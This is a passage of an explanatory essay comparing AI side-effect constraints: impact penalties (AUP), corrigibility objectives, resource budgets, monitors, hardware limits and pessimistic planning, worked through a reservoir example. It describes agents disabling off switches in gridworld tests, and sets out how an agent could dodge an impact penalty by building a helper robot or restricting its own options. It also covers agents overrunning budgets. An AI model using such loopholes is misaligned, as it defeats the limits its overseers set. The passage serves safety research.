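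They also write that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to their problem. POWER rewards an agent for gaining options as well as for keeping them, while AUP penalizes gains. The theorem therefore supports penalizing the loss of options, but the case for penalizing gains depends on the separate argument about the off switch.

### From small grids to SafeLife

The first experiments used five grid puzzles with at most dozens of states. In each, the agent moves one square at a time for up to 20 steps. Completing the task is worth 1 point, and causing the puzzle's one possible side effect subtracts 2 points from a score that the agent never sees. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary goals, each a random reward for every state, none of which referred to the side effects. Two of the puzzles check for perverse behavior. In one, the agent is rewarded for rescuing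 a vase from a conveyor belt and should not then put it back to reduce its measured impact. In the other, the agent should not stop a pallet moving toward a person.

| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting the vase back | Stopping the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | avoided | avoided | avoided | avoided | avoided |
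| AUP without a world model | avoided | avoided | failed | avoided | avoided |
| AUP, losses only | avoided | avoided | failed | avoided | avoided |
| Relative reachability | avoided | avoided | failed | failed | avoided |
| No penalty | failed | failed | failed | avoided | avoided |

The version without a world model failed the hardest test, the off switch, because it compared each action with a single step of inaction. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so for the goal of staying switched on, disabling it immediately changed the attainable value by only 1, while the difference between staying on and shutting down was 250. The version that passed planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. It compared actions with inaction from the current state onward, which also kept it from putting the vase back. In the crate puzzle, as few as five random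 goals were enough to pass.

The 2022 theorem paper ran a broader test on the crate and person puzzles. Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 random true goals, revealed each one at step 10, and compared an AUP agent with one that had no penalty. AUP scored higher on 780 of the 1,000 goals in the crate puzzle but on only 493 in the person puzzle, and they say they are unsure why the second result differs. In the person puzzle, AUP's median advantage was slightly negative, but a minority of large gains made the average positive.

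In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much larger test bed and judged that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It gets no reward for green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them.

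Turner and colleagues took up the challenge in 2020 with a single auxiliary goal. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress each screen into one number, and that number became the goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how to pursue the goal before it started on the task with the penalty switched on. The experimenters compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty:

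- On the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% of the side effects and earned slightly more reward.
- On a task that required removing red cells, it caused about 75% of the side effects for similar reward.
- On a harder building task, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward.
- On a building task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward.

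A cruder penalty on every changed cell matched or beat AUP on side effects in the first three tasks, but agents trained with it earned less reward, and usually none in the fourth. This is decent evidence that AUP handles a changing environment better than a simple count of changes does. But the experimenters tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the experimenters, and with a large enough λ the agent stopped moving.

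Later researchers mostly kept the form of the penalty and changed its parts. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, place AUP in a family of measures that add up weighted differences in value, and note that someone must still specify the tasks the agent might want to pursue. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that averages over several value functions but counts only losses in value. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the value functions with arbitrary scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust λ after each observed failure so that the failure rate approaches a chosen target. The resulting guarantee covers only failures that someone can observe and score.

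Tests of current language-model agents can instead list what an agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks in simulated email, calendar and ticket systems, and specified the authorized changes for each task. The models made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. One typical error was to forward one of two emails with the same subject without asking which the user meant. AUP would probably miss that error, because sending the wrong email hardly alters what the agent could do next. An explicit list works here because the software, unlike a physical environment such as a river, records every change in a form that evaluators can name in advance.

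### One objective among five

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility preservation (AUP) as one part of a design for a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five objectives in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, keep impact low (the role of AUP), and do the task.

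The fourth objective adapts AUP to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world and relies on probabilities. The penalty is the average amount by which an action changes the agent's expected scores on the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, one of which scores 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6 and doesn't change its expected scores on the other two goals, the penalty is 0.3/3 = 0.1.

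Nayebi enforces this order with weights. If the task reward lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest possible penalty above zero, the weight on low impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the ratio must exceed 20, so weights of 21 and 1 suffice. Any action with a measurable impact then loses at least 2.1 points, while task rewards can differ by at most 2, so no success at the task can outweigh even the smallest measured impact. Armstrong and Levinstein bounded their task utility for a similar reason, but they allowed success at a task to justify some impact.

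Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and has zero measured impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to its learning and planning errors.

The extension to many rounds is weaker than the single-round result. The weights alone can satisfy the theorem's conditions only when γ is below about 1/3, even in the most favorable case, and beyond that Nayebi relies on capping the rewards. The gridworld agents used γ = 0.996. The bound on violations also contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds and, at γ = 0.3, reaches roughly 73,000 after ten rounds, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative. The single-round result is solid, and it shows how a low-impact term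 can fit into a provable design without being the only source of safety.

### Unknown values and missing variables

AUP addresses a designer's ignorance of what people value. A designer can also be ignorant of what exists, and the two problems are easy to confuse because both lead to harms that nobody listed.

If the model of the room omits the vase, it has only two states, A and B, and the agent can reach both whether or not it has smashed the vase. Every goal over those two states therefore has the same attainable value either way. The chance of a penalty was 97% with five random goals when the model included the vase, but without it the chance is zero for any number of goals.

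The reservoir example has both problems. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a point for each day on which the release is at least 5, and treat the operator's usual release of 10 as the "do nothing" action. Releasing nothing on the first day lowers that goal's attainable value for the week from 7 to 6, so AUP penalizes drying out the riverbed even though no rule covers it. Many random goals over volumes and releases would also lead to a penalty. AUP misses the cold water from the lower outlet, however, because the model doesn't distinguish the outlets, so no goal defined over it can either.

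The formal results have this limit built in. In the 2022 theorem, the true goal is a function of the model's states, so if those states leave out river temperature, a designer who cared about it could not state that goal. Nayebi's version extends the original AUP by letting the agent hold beliefs about variables it can't observe. If the model included river temperature but the river had no thermometer, the penalty could still respond to the agent's estimate. But the beliefs range over a fixed set of states, so the agent can't hold beliefs about a variable those states leave out.

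The experiments don't test what happens when variables are missing from the agent's state either. The crate, the person and the off switch were all part of the state that the agent used, and the green cells were on the SafeLife agent's screen. In every case the agent could observe what it might damage and lacked only a reason to avoid damaging it.

A defender could reply that the SafeLife agent had no hand-written model and learned its value functions from experience. If cold water repeatedly led regulators to restrict the dam, a learned value function might reflect the loss without any variable for temperature. This could happen, but only after the harm had occurred many times and had reduced the agent's own options. A verifier that calculates the values from a world model also can't rely on this kind of learning.

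Turner and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, using a few auxiliary goals related to the job. An agent that had learned to handle vases, clean floors and run machinery could carry the value functions for those skills into a new task and avoid anything that interfered with them. This seems likely to work better than random goals, but somebody has to choose the goals for the domain, so the constraint is no longer generic. Turner and colleagues also note that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

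### Building a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could do and accounts for people's options only indirectly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which puts harm to the recipient first. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, showed how an agent could exploit this gap by building a second agent, whose abilities the penalty doesn't count.

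*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a small grid with two buttons. The agent's task is to press the blue one, and its only auxiliary goal is to press the red one. The attainable value of the auxiliary goal depends on the agent's distance from the red button. The agent uses nearby parts to build a robot without legs, programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the task, and only then attaches the legs. During construction, the agent's best way to reach the red button is still to walk there, so the attainable value doesn't change and the penalty is zero. The agent then does nothing, which has no penalty because the penalty is measured against doing nothing, and the robot pursues the task without any penalty.

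Looking further ahead closes only part of this loophole. The agent can program the helper to protect the agent's prospects if the agent ever pursues the red-button goal, and otherwise to act freely. The penalty depends on what would happen if the agent pursued that goal, which it never does. Armstrong grants that the helper can't be entirely free if the lookahead assumes inaction, as the nine-step version in the gridworlds does, because the agent then behaves just as the lookahead assumes. The helper must then avoid pressing the red button, but it can walk past it, which the agent could not do without a penalty. The part of the penalty that covers losses is harder to evade. An agent that gives its only pair of legs to the helper can no longer reach the red button itself, and is penalized for that.

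The helper is one case of a more general problem. The penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so an agent can lower it by restricting them in advance. In Armstrong's grid, a robot that could lock its own steering could then move straight past the red button without a penalty, because it could no longer turn toward the button.

Defenders have proposed several repairs, including an auxiliary goal whose value changes when the agent creates a helper. Armstrong, commenting on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, answers that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks nobody can give. Elsewhere he illustrates the difficulty with a boulder rolling past the red button. The boulder's momentum determines its path, much as a program determines a robot's. He adds that penalizing the helper's creation works only if the penalty exceeds those the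 agent would avoid by creating it.

Another fix makes the agent's own task the auxiliary goal and penalizes the agent only for becoming better able to achieve it. Building a helper that made the agent far more effective would seem to trigger this penalty. But the agent can program the helper to hold it back for one turn once the helper is finished. Finishing the helper on time then delays the agent by one turn, as does pausing work for a turn, so building shows no gain over doing nothing.

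Nayebi's answer is to make the creation of a new agent an explicit action and to require every new agent to inherit the same five objectives. This is the most promising of the three answers when the designers control how new agents are created, as on a software platform where an agent can start a new process only through a monitored command. However, Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, after an attacker has modified it, will ever violate the objectives. Checks over a fixed number of steps remain feasible.

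How much the objection matters depends on what the system can do. The reservoir controller only outputs seven release volumes, so it cannot build a robot. An agent that writes and runs code routinely starts new processes, and it can ask people or other AI systems to act for it. AUP would need a separate rule about what such an agent may create and whom it may instruct.

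## The case for limiting resources, reach and time

AUP does not specify what an agent may build or whom it may instruct. Other designers start with such limits, capping the energy, money or computing time a system can use, the range of its actuators, the number of actions it can take, the networks it can reach and how long it can run. The rationale is that an AI's means are easier to limit than its effects. Each capped quantity is a property of the system or its interface, so an engineer can measure it without predicting what will happen to a river or a market.

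Limiting an AI's goal doesn't limit the means it uses to achieve that goal. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, illustrates this with the broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Suppose Mickey Mouse tells the broomstick to have a cauldron at least 90% full by 1 p.m. The goal covers one cauldron and a few hours, and an outcome either meets it or doesn't. But a broomstick that maximizes the probability of success can never be certain that its cameras work. Another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so it keeps pouring and floods the workshop. Arbital's remedy is a broomstick that accepts any plan with a 95% chance of success. A cap of 30 buckets would also prevent the flood, and Mickey could enforce it without knowing how the broomstick reasons.

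In *Limited AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that an advanced AI built for limited tasks may need only limited material and cognitive powers. He would rather a system never run a dangerous search than rely on the search returning a safe answer. Limiting computing time also helps when the specification is a rough proxy, because the system is less likely to find an odd plan that satisfies the proxy and still does harm. Yudkowsky also warns that good limits are harder to design than they look, because a system can often derive a specific ability from more general ones.

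### Three limits for the reservoir

Suppose the AI system may release at most 12 units a day, may move the valves at most 4 times a day, and loses its authority after 7 days. To write this formally, the modeler adds counters to the state: r for the water released so far today, k for today's valve movements, and d for the number of the current day since approval. The specification is

r ≤ 12, k ≤ 4 and d ≤ 7 whenever the controller is active

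The verifier checks the planned releases and valve movements against the limits, without using inflow or volume. The result therefore holds during the storm that invalidated the original guarantee, and would hold even if the model were wrong about everything in the river.

The limits rule out the plan that alternated releases of 20 and 0. They allow one that alternates 12 and 0, which needs one valve movement a day and keeps the volume within its limits, but still leaves the riverbed dry on three days out of seven. Releasing nothing uses none of the budget but can overfill the reservoir. The cap can also push the volume above its limit of 550. If the storm brings 30 a day for three days, a controller that releases 20 a day ends at 530, but one held to 12 ends at 554.

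A limit on reach is better at preventing cold-water releases from the lower outlet. A cap on valve movements doesn't prevent them, because switching outlets takes two movements and the controller is allowed four. But the controller needs only one outlet to manage volume, so an engineer who connected it only to the equipment its task requires would leave the lower outlet disconnected, even without thinking about fish. This generic constraint works because the engineer only has to list the dam's valves, not everything downstream, which would be impossible.

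### Checking that the budget is large enough

A verifier needs almost no world model to prove that a system stays within a budget. Determining whether the system can do its job within that budget is harder and does require a world model. Probabilistic model checkers, which calculate the chance that a modeled system behaves as required, treat this second problem as cost-bounded reachability, the probability of reaching a goal before some resource runs out.

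The classical method stores the counters in the state, which makes the model larger. The permitted values of k and d form 5 × 7 = 35 combinations, so each state of the reservoir model can become 35 states. A weekly release budget of 75, tracked in whole units, has 76 possible values, which raises the figure to 2,660. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) gives three algorithms that handle any cost bound without enlarging the state space. Storm, a widely used model checker, also leaves the counters out of the state, attaching costs to the model and running a series of checks on the smaller version (*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020).

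Engineers can also use the same methods to calculate the budget needed for a chosen probability of success. If the reservoir's modeler attached probabilities to the inflow, a model checker could find how many valve movements the controller needs to keep the volume in range with 99% probability, which would be a better basis for the cap than a guess.

Checking several budgets at once is harder than checking one. If the running totals can only rise, a verifier can decide in at most exponential time whether any strategy meets all the limits with the required probabilities. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) reports that if the totals can also fall, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case. A trading agent that spends and earns in several currencies is therefore harder to verify in advance than a controller with a fixed allowance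 of valve movements.

### Enforcing limits while the system runs

Designers can also skip proving anything about the AI system and have a separate monitor stop it when a counter reaches its limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a case from late 2025 in which two AI agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. It proposes a contract that sets an expiry time and budgets for an agent's tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), calls, time and money. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its helpers, so the total can't grow. This closes part of the loophole that Armstrong found in AUP, as long as the helpers draw on the same account and can't find supplies of their own.

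On 70 programming problems, agents under contract used an average of 3,461 tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, while agents without a contract used an average of 34,606 tokens and solved 60.0%. Ye and Tan found the difference in solve rates statistically insignificant, but with 70 problems a real loss of several points could easily go undetected. In a separate test on 50 research topics, no delegation exceeded the parent budget.

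Token limits are less exact than limits on calls or time, because the monitor can count a call's tokens only when the call ends. In one research run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. To prevent this, a system has to reserve an estimated number of tokens before each call. Khan (2026) reports in *Token Budgets* that a cautious default estimator reserved four to six times as many tokens as the calls used, and that charges for some models include hidden reasoning that no advance estimate reliably covers.

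Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets. A simple four-line counter kept a single agent within its cap in all 30 trials. When several helpers ran in parallel and the counter wasn't locked, they overspent in all 30 trials, because each could check the balance before the others had deducted their usage. With a properly locked counter, there were no overruns. Khan's own tool uses Rust's type system so that a program that copies a budget or spends it twice won't compile. This is a modest and useful kind of formal verification that checks the bookkeeping.

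*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a more general system that compiles obligations from laws, contracts or company policy into run-time checks on agents that use software tools. Each obligation becomes a constraint with a source, a class, a test, a place where the test runs and a response. Hard constraints block an action before it happens, soft ones slow the agent down or log the event, and escalation constraints pass the decision to a person.

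Besanson also shows why a hard limit differs from a penalty. Suppose an action has a 99.5% chance of earning 10 points and a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule, which carries a penalty of 990 points. Its expected value is 9.95 − 4.95 = 5, so an agent that would otherwise earn 0 will take the risk. With a larger penalty, the agent would still take the risk if the chance of breaking the rule were small enough.

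He tested the system on simulated purchasing, with 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, spending of €475,000 or more in 24 hours was supposed to trigger a slowdown, and new suppliers needed review. The agent's reward was the total it spent, which deliberately pushed it toward breaking the rules. The averages per run were:

| Method | Large orders without approval | Breaches of the 24-hour limit | New suppliers without review | Referrals to people | Added delay per step |
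|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 950 | 132 | 0 | 0 ms |
| Filter on the agent's output | 19.4 | 947 | 133 | 0 | 7 ms |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 936 | 129 | 0 | 12 ms |
| General policy engine | 0 | 937 | 0 | 134 | 15 ms |
| SARC | 0 | 99 | 0 | 160 | 21 ms |

The zeros were nearly guaranteed because the simulation gave the system exact tests for each rule. Besanson attributes the drop in breaches to the slowdown response and expects a policy engine with the same response to do about as well. He modeled the delays instead of measuring them. The result supports running a check before the action where possible, but it is weak evidence about real purchasing.

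### Limits in hardware

An attacker, or a capable enough agent, might alter the software that enforces an agent's limits. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Robin Young (2025) therefore proposes physical bounds on an agent's speed, force and reach that hold whatever state its software is in. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips in response to current and can't be stopped by persuasion. Software would still define what the system should do, within limits set by the hardware.

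The argument for this division is that no finite specification captures harm completely and that a software system can't efficiently check its own interpretation of its rules. Young proves that even a highly simplified version of this check is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, though quick checks may be possible in ordinary cases. Even if neither claim held, physical limits would be useful because software sometimes fails, and a mechanical stop on the dam's gate would still be there when it did. Young calls the hardware part a conceptual agenda and leaves mapping which limits existing robots could enforce physically to future work.

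A crude physical limit can protect people even when whoever sets it understands little about what is being limited. Dalrymple's example, reported in Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, is that someone who knows nothing about music can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. This works because music damages hearing through its loudness. No single limit would work this way for an AI system that can do harm in many ways.

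Dalrymple and colleagues count hardware limits among the "low-hanging fruit" of their approach, because such limits need no complex specification or world model. They suggest chips restricted to one place or a set lifetime, remote throttles, and kill switches. Much of this list comes from Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes on-chip throttles that can slow AI workloads by degrees and that software cannot bypass. The design reuses circuits that processors already contain.

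Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend deploying a system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period is easier to verify and limits the build-up of model error. At the same 1% daily chance of error, the reservoir's 93% guarantee for a week would fall below 3% over a year. Renewing a weekly permit 52 times would also leave the yearly guarantee below 3%, unless each renewal checked the model against what actually happened. Shutdown also needs care, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in traffic. The dam's valves can't simply close when the period ends, so control has to pass to the operator's schedule.

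Kolly and Segerie describe an earlier plan of Dalrymple's that trains agents to stop after a set time. Narrow agents would work for about a minute, and the policy directing them for about a week. The reward would turn negative if an agent failed to stop in time, which gives it a reason to finish and shut down. But a week is long enough to ruin a spawning season, and the time limit doesn't stop effects the agent has already set in motion.

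### Cheap outputs with large effects

Critics object that effects don't scale with the resources that produce them. Sending a false flood warning to the towns below a dam takes a single network request, publishing a design for a toxin takes a few thousand words, and one market order can trigger automatic selling by other traders. A climate simulation, however, can occupy a data center for a month and change nothing outside it. A resource budget tight enough to prevent the flood warning would leave the simulation no computing time.

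Builders of budget systems recognize this limitation. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a run-time system for AI agents, specifies that a budget limits how much permitted work may run but "does not authorize that work", and that correcting the accounts afterwards can't undo an external effect. Arbital likewise treats limited effort and limited impact as separate requirements, since a broomstick that settles for a 95% chance of filling the cauldron could still flood the workshop in the process.

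Physical bounds face the same objection. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that current work on robots keeps them from bumping into people but leaves the AI model's decisions unguarded. A robot arm that respects every limit on speed and force can still hand a child a bottle of bleach. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for layers of context-aware safeguards, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions.

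Supporters reply that a budget should come with a limit on the kinds of output allowed. Ye and Tan's contracts include a list of permitted tools, so an agent hired to analyze data can't make payments even if it can technically reach the payment service. Besanson adds a rule that a delegated action runs only with the authority that every agent in the chain of command holds, which stops an agent from handing forbidden work to a less restricted one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

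The reply works where outputs are few and each has a fixed meaning. A controller that can only send one valve a number between 0 and 12 can do harm only through that valve. The DNA synthesizer is a harder case because somebody has to know which sequences are dangerous, which makes the limit partly domain-specific. For an agent that writes messages or code, the category "email" includes both meeting reminders and fraud. To separate them, the verifier would need a model of how readers respond, which the resource limit was supposed to make unnecessary. A cap of 50 emails a day still has some value, because the agent can send at most 50 bad ones before someone has a chance to notice.

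## The case for avoiding actions the model cannot predict with confidence

A cap of 50 emails a day treats a routine meeting reminder the same as a message unlike any the agent has sent before. A predictability constraint distinguishes them by penalizing an action when the agent can't confidently predict its result, even if nobody can name a harm it would cause.

Supporters argue that unlisted harms are more likely to come from untried actions. If the operator's release of 10 a day were killing fish, someone would probably have noticed after a few years. There is no such evidence for a plan that alternates between 20 and 0. Designers can find out which actions lack a track record even if they can't list every harm.

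### Checking a plan against several models

One way to account for ignorance is to test a plan in several world models and accept it only if it passes in all of them. The reservoir model already does this on a small scale with its range of inflows. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached.

Suppose a hydrologist thinks a wet year could bring as much as 18 a day. In the wet-year model, the operator's schedule could push the volume to 556, so the schedule fails. Releasing 12 a day keeps the volume between 472 and 542 in both models, so that plan passes. With a set of models, engineers reject any plan that fails in even one of them. If they had instead given the wet-year model a probability of 1%, the operator's schedule would have had at least a 99% chance of staying within limits, and they might have accepted it.

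A robust Markov decision process applies this rule at every step. An ordinary Markov decision process gives, for each state and action, one probability distribution over the next state. The robust version allows a set of distributions and judges a policy by the worst of them. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the objective as

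max over π of ( min over m in M of J(π, m) )

where M is the set of models and J is the expected total reward. An action with a long record has a narrow set of possible results. An untried action has a wide set, and the worst result in a wide set is usually bad.

Because an accurate and readable model of human behavior may be impossible, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the modeler list a set of ways each person might behave and that the verifier check the specification for every one. Dalrymple's original Safeguarded AI thesis calls for a single modeling language that can express both probabilities and sets, and for AI systems to search for the worst case among the possibilities.

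A designer still needs some way to obtain the set. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object that earlier work on robust policies assumed roughly known transition probabilities for every state. To learn them, an agent would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### Staying where the model is accurate

Dalrymple and colleagues make a different proposal for models built on physics. Physicists have good reason to trust their best theories completely in certain domains, even though physics is unfinished. A specification can therefore require that the system never move anything out of those domains.

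The same requirement works for simpler models. Suppose the engineers calibrated the reservoir model on releases between 5 and 15 a day and volumes between 460 and 540, and they add those ranges to the specification. The plan that alternates releases of 20 and 0 now fails on the first day. The plan that alternates 12 and 0, which the resource limits allowed, fails on the second. The ranges rule out both plans without anyone having to consider the riverbed.

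Using a model to prove that the system stays in the region where the model is accurate is not circular, because the proof proceeds one step at a time. The system starts inside the region, so the model predicts the next state correctly. If that state is also inside, the model predicts the one after it correctly too. The first step out of the region would start inside it, so the model would predict that step correctly and the verifier would catch it. The argument fails only if the region the engineers drew includes states where the model is wrong.

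A model based on fundamental physics makes confident predictions across such a wide range of situations that requiring a system to stay within that range barely limits its impact. Floods and stock market crashes both obey known physics. The requirement makes a proof more trustworthy, but it works as a general limit on impact only when the model is empirical and its range is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect physics-based models to need immense computation, so engineers would have to use coarser models that provably abstract the physics.

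### Sending unknown actions to a halt state

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try anything out. A planner in this position often exploits errors in the learned model, because a mistake about an untried action can make it look profitable. Kidambi and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, removed the temptation in four steps:

1. Learn several models of the dynamics from the record.
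2. Mark a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold.
3. Build a pessimistic copy of the environment in which every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, with reward −κ and no way out.
4. Plan in the pessimistic copy.

Suppose three learned models predict tomorrow's reservoir volume. For a release of 10 they predict 499, 500 and 501. For a release of 20, which the operator has never tried, they predict 486, 490 and 497. If the threshold for disagreement is 5, the release of 10 counts as known and the release of 20 leads to HALT. If each ordinary day earns 1 point and the penalty κ for entering HALT is 100, the system cannot earn enough in a week to offset the penalty. A verifier can instead drop the rewards, treat HALT as a violation and prove that the plan never reaches it.

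Researchers still use the construction. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the canonical method of its type, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version that ends the episode at an unknown pair without the large negative reward.

Ni and colleagues question whether the pessimism is necessary. Their agent, NEUBAY, averages over plausible models instead of planning for the worst one, and adapts as it learns which model fits. Across 33 benchmark datasets it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best when the data were poor. They illustrate why with an example of two slot machines. The data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. A strong enough penalty keeps an agent on that machine forever, even if the other is better.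 An agent without the penalty tries the other machine briefly and then settles on the better one.

This is a real drawback of pessimism. But trying an unfamiliar slot machine uses up a few pulls, while trying the reservoir's lower outlet could ruin a spawning season, so the result is weak evidence against caution where harm is irreversible. Even NEUBAY ends its simulations early when its models' predictions differ too much.

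### Monitoring and handing over to a backup

No check made in advance can catch an inflow that every model ruled out, so run-time checks and a backup controller remain necessary. Dalrymple's thesis adds two requirements. The monitor should track the quantities the safety proof relies on, because an unexpected value invalidates the proof. The backup controller should have guarantees that hold in a wider range of situations, even if it performs worse.

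Switching to the backup helps only if the backup can still succeed from the volume at which it takes over. Suppose the backup releases the maximum of 20 a day, and the engineers want it to handle a three-day storm with an inflow of 30 a day. The monitor takes a day to detect the storm, and during that day the normal release of 10 lets the volume rise by 20. The volume then rises by 10 on each of the next two days, for a total of 40. To stay within the specified limit of 550, it has to be at or below 510 when the storm begins. The operator's schedule can reach 512 on the sixth day, so it would need a small adjustment.

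The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound in the 2024 framework shows how much a monitor is worth. With a per-step error probability ε of 0.001, the guarantee over 100 steps holds with probability at least

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

After 1,000 steps the figure is 0.37. To keep 99% confidence over 100 steps, ε has to be about 0.0001.

Engineers can lower ε by widening the range the model predicts. Suppose inflow leaves the range from 8 to 12 on one day in 100, and the range from 8 to 18 on one day in 1,000. Over 100 days, the wider range raises the guarantee from 37% to 90%, but fewer plans will pass. A monitor can also lower ε. If it catches nine out of ten departures from the wider range in time for the backup to keep the volume within limits, the effective error falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the guarantee rises from 90% to 99%.

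All these figures depend on an estimate of ε. Decades of gauge readings can provide one for inflow, but existing records cannot show how often unrecorded kinds of events will happen.

### A theorem about precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that an agent can avoid harms its designers don't know how to describe. Their idealized agent starts with a countable set of world models, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. At each step, it does the following:

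- It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight.
- For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it chooses the policy for which this worst case is best.
- It hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted policy, if every policy has a worst case of zero. It may also do so if the mentor seems likely to achieve much more.

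Let E be an event that has never happened. The theorem bounds the chance that the agent, acting without the mentor, is ever the first to cause it:

P(agent causes E first) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E, a pessimistic model that is identical to the true world until E happens, after which every reward is zero.

The proof depends on this twin. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The true world's weight will probably never fall far below its starting value, so the twin's probably won't either. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays among the models the agent consults. Causing E has no value in the twin, so the agent either finds a better action or turns to the mentor.

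In the dam example, E could be the first use of the lower outlet. If the operator has never opened it, one of the agent's models will predict that all reward ends when it opens, and the agent will leave it closed even if no one has mentioned temperature or fish. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the chance that the agent causes E below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999.

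The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that its rewards always stay above some positive minimum. It also assumes that a program can detect E from the history of actions and observations within a limit on computing time and memory, and that the agent's models include every world that fits a corresponding limit. The mentor has to be safe too, because anything the mentor does becomes a precedent. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero, but they give no rate for either. They say the agent is tractable only when its set of models is very simple.

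*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler agent with stronger results. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. Suppose L is 99, a familiar plan is worth 0.9, and the agent believes a new one yields −99 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The new plan has an expected value of 1 − 100p, so the agent will try it only if p is below 0.001.

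A mentor takes over whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent matches its best mentor on all but a shrinking share of steps, and they give a rate for this, which the 2020 paper did not. They also prove that the agent's own optimizing policy never triggers a simple, computable condition unless a mentor has triggered it before. The agent is a mathematical idealization because its ideal prior covers every computable world, and no computer can calculate with that prior exactly.

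Supervising an agent takes up a mentor's time, and researchers disagree about whether agents need mentors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can earn high reward in environments with irreversible mistakes if it can ask a mentor for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when its inputs look unfamiliar, provided it starts with a policy that works well in familiar conditions. Abstaining requires a safe default, and an agent controlling a dam has no obvious one because releasing no water can overfill the reservoir.

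### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

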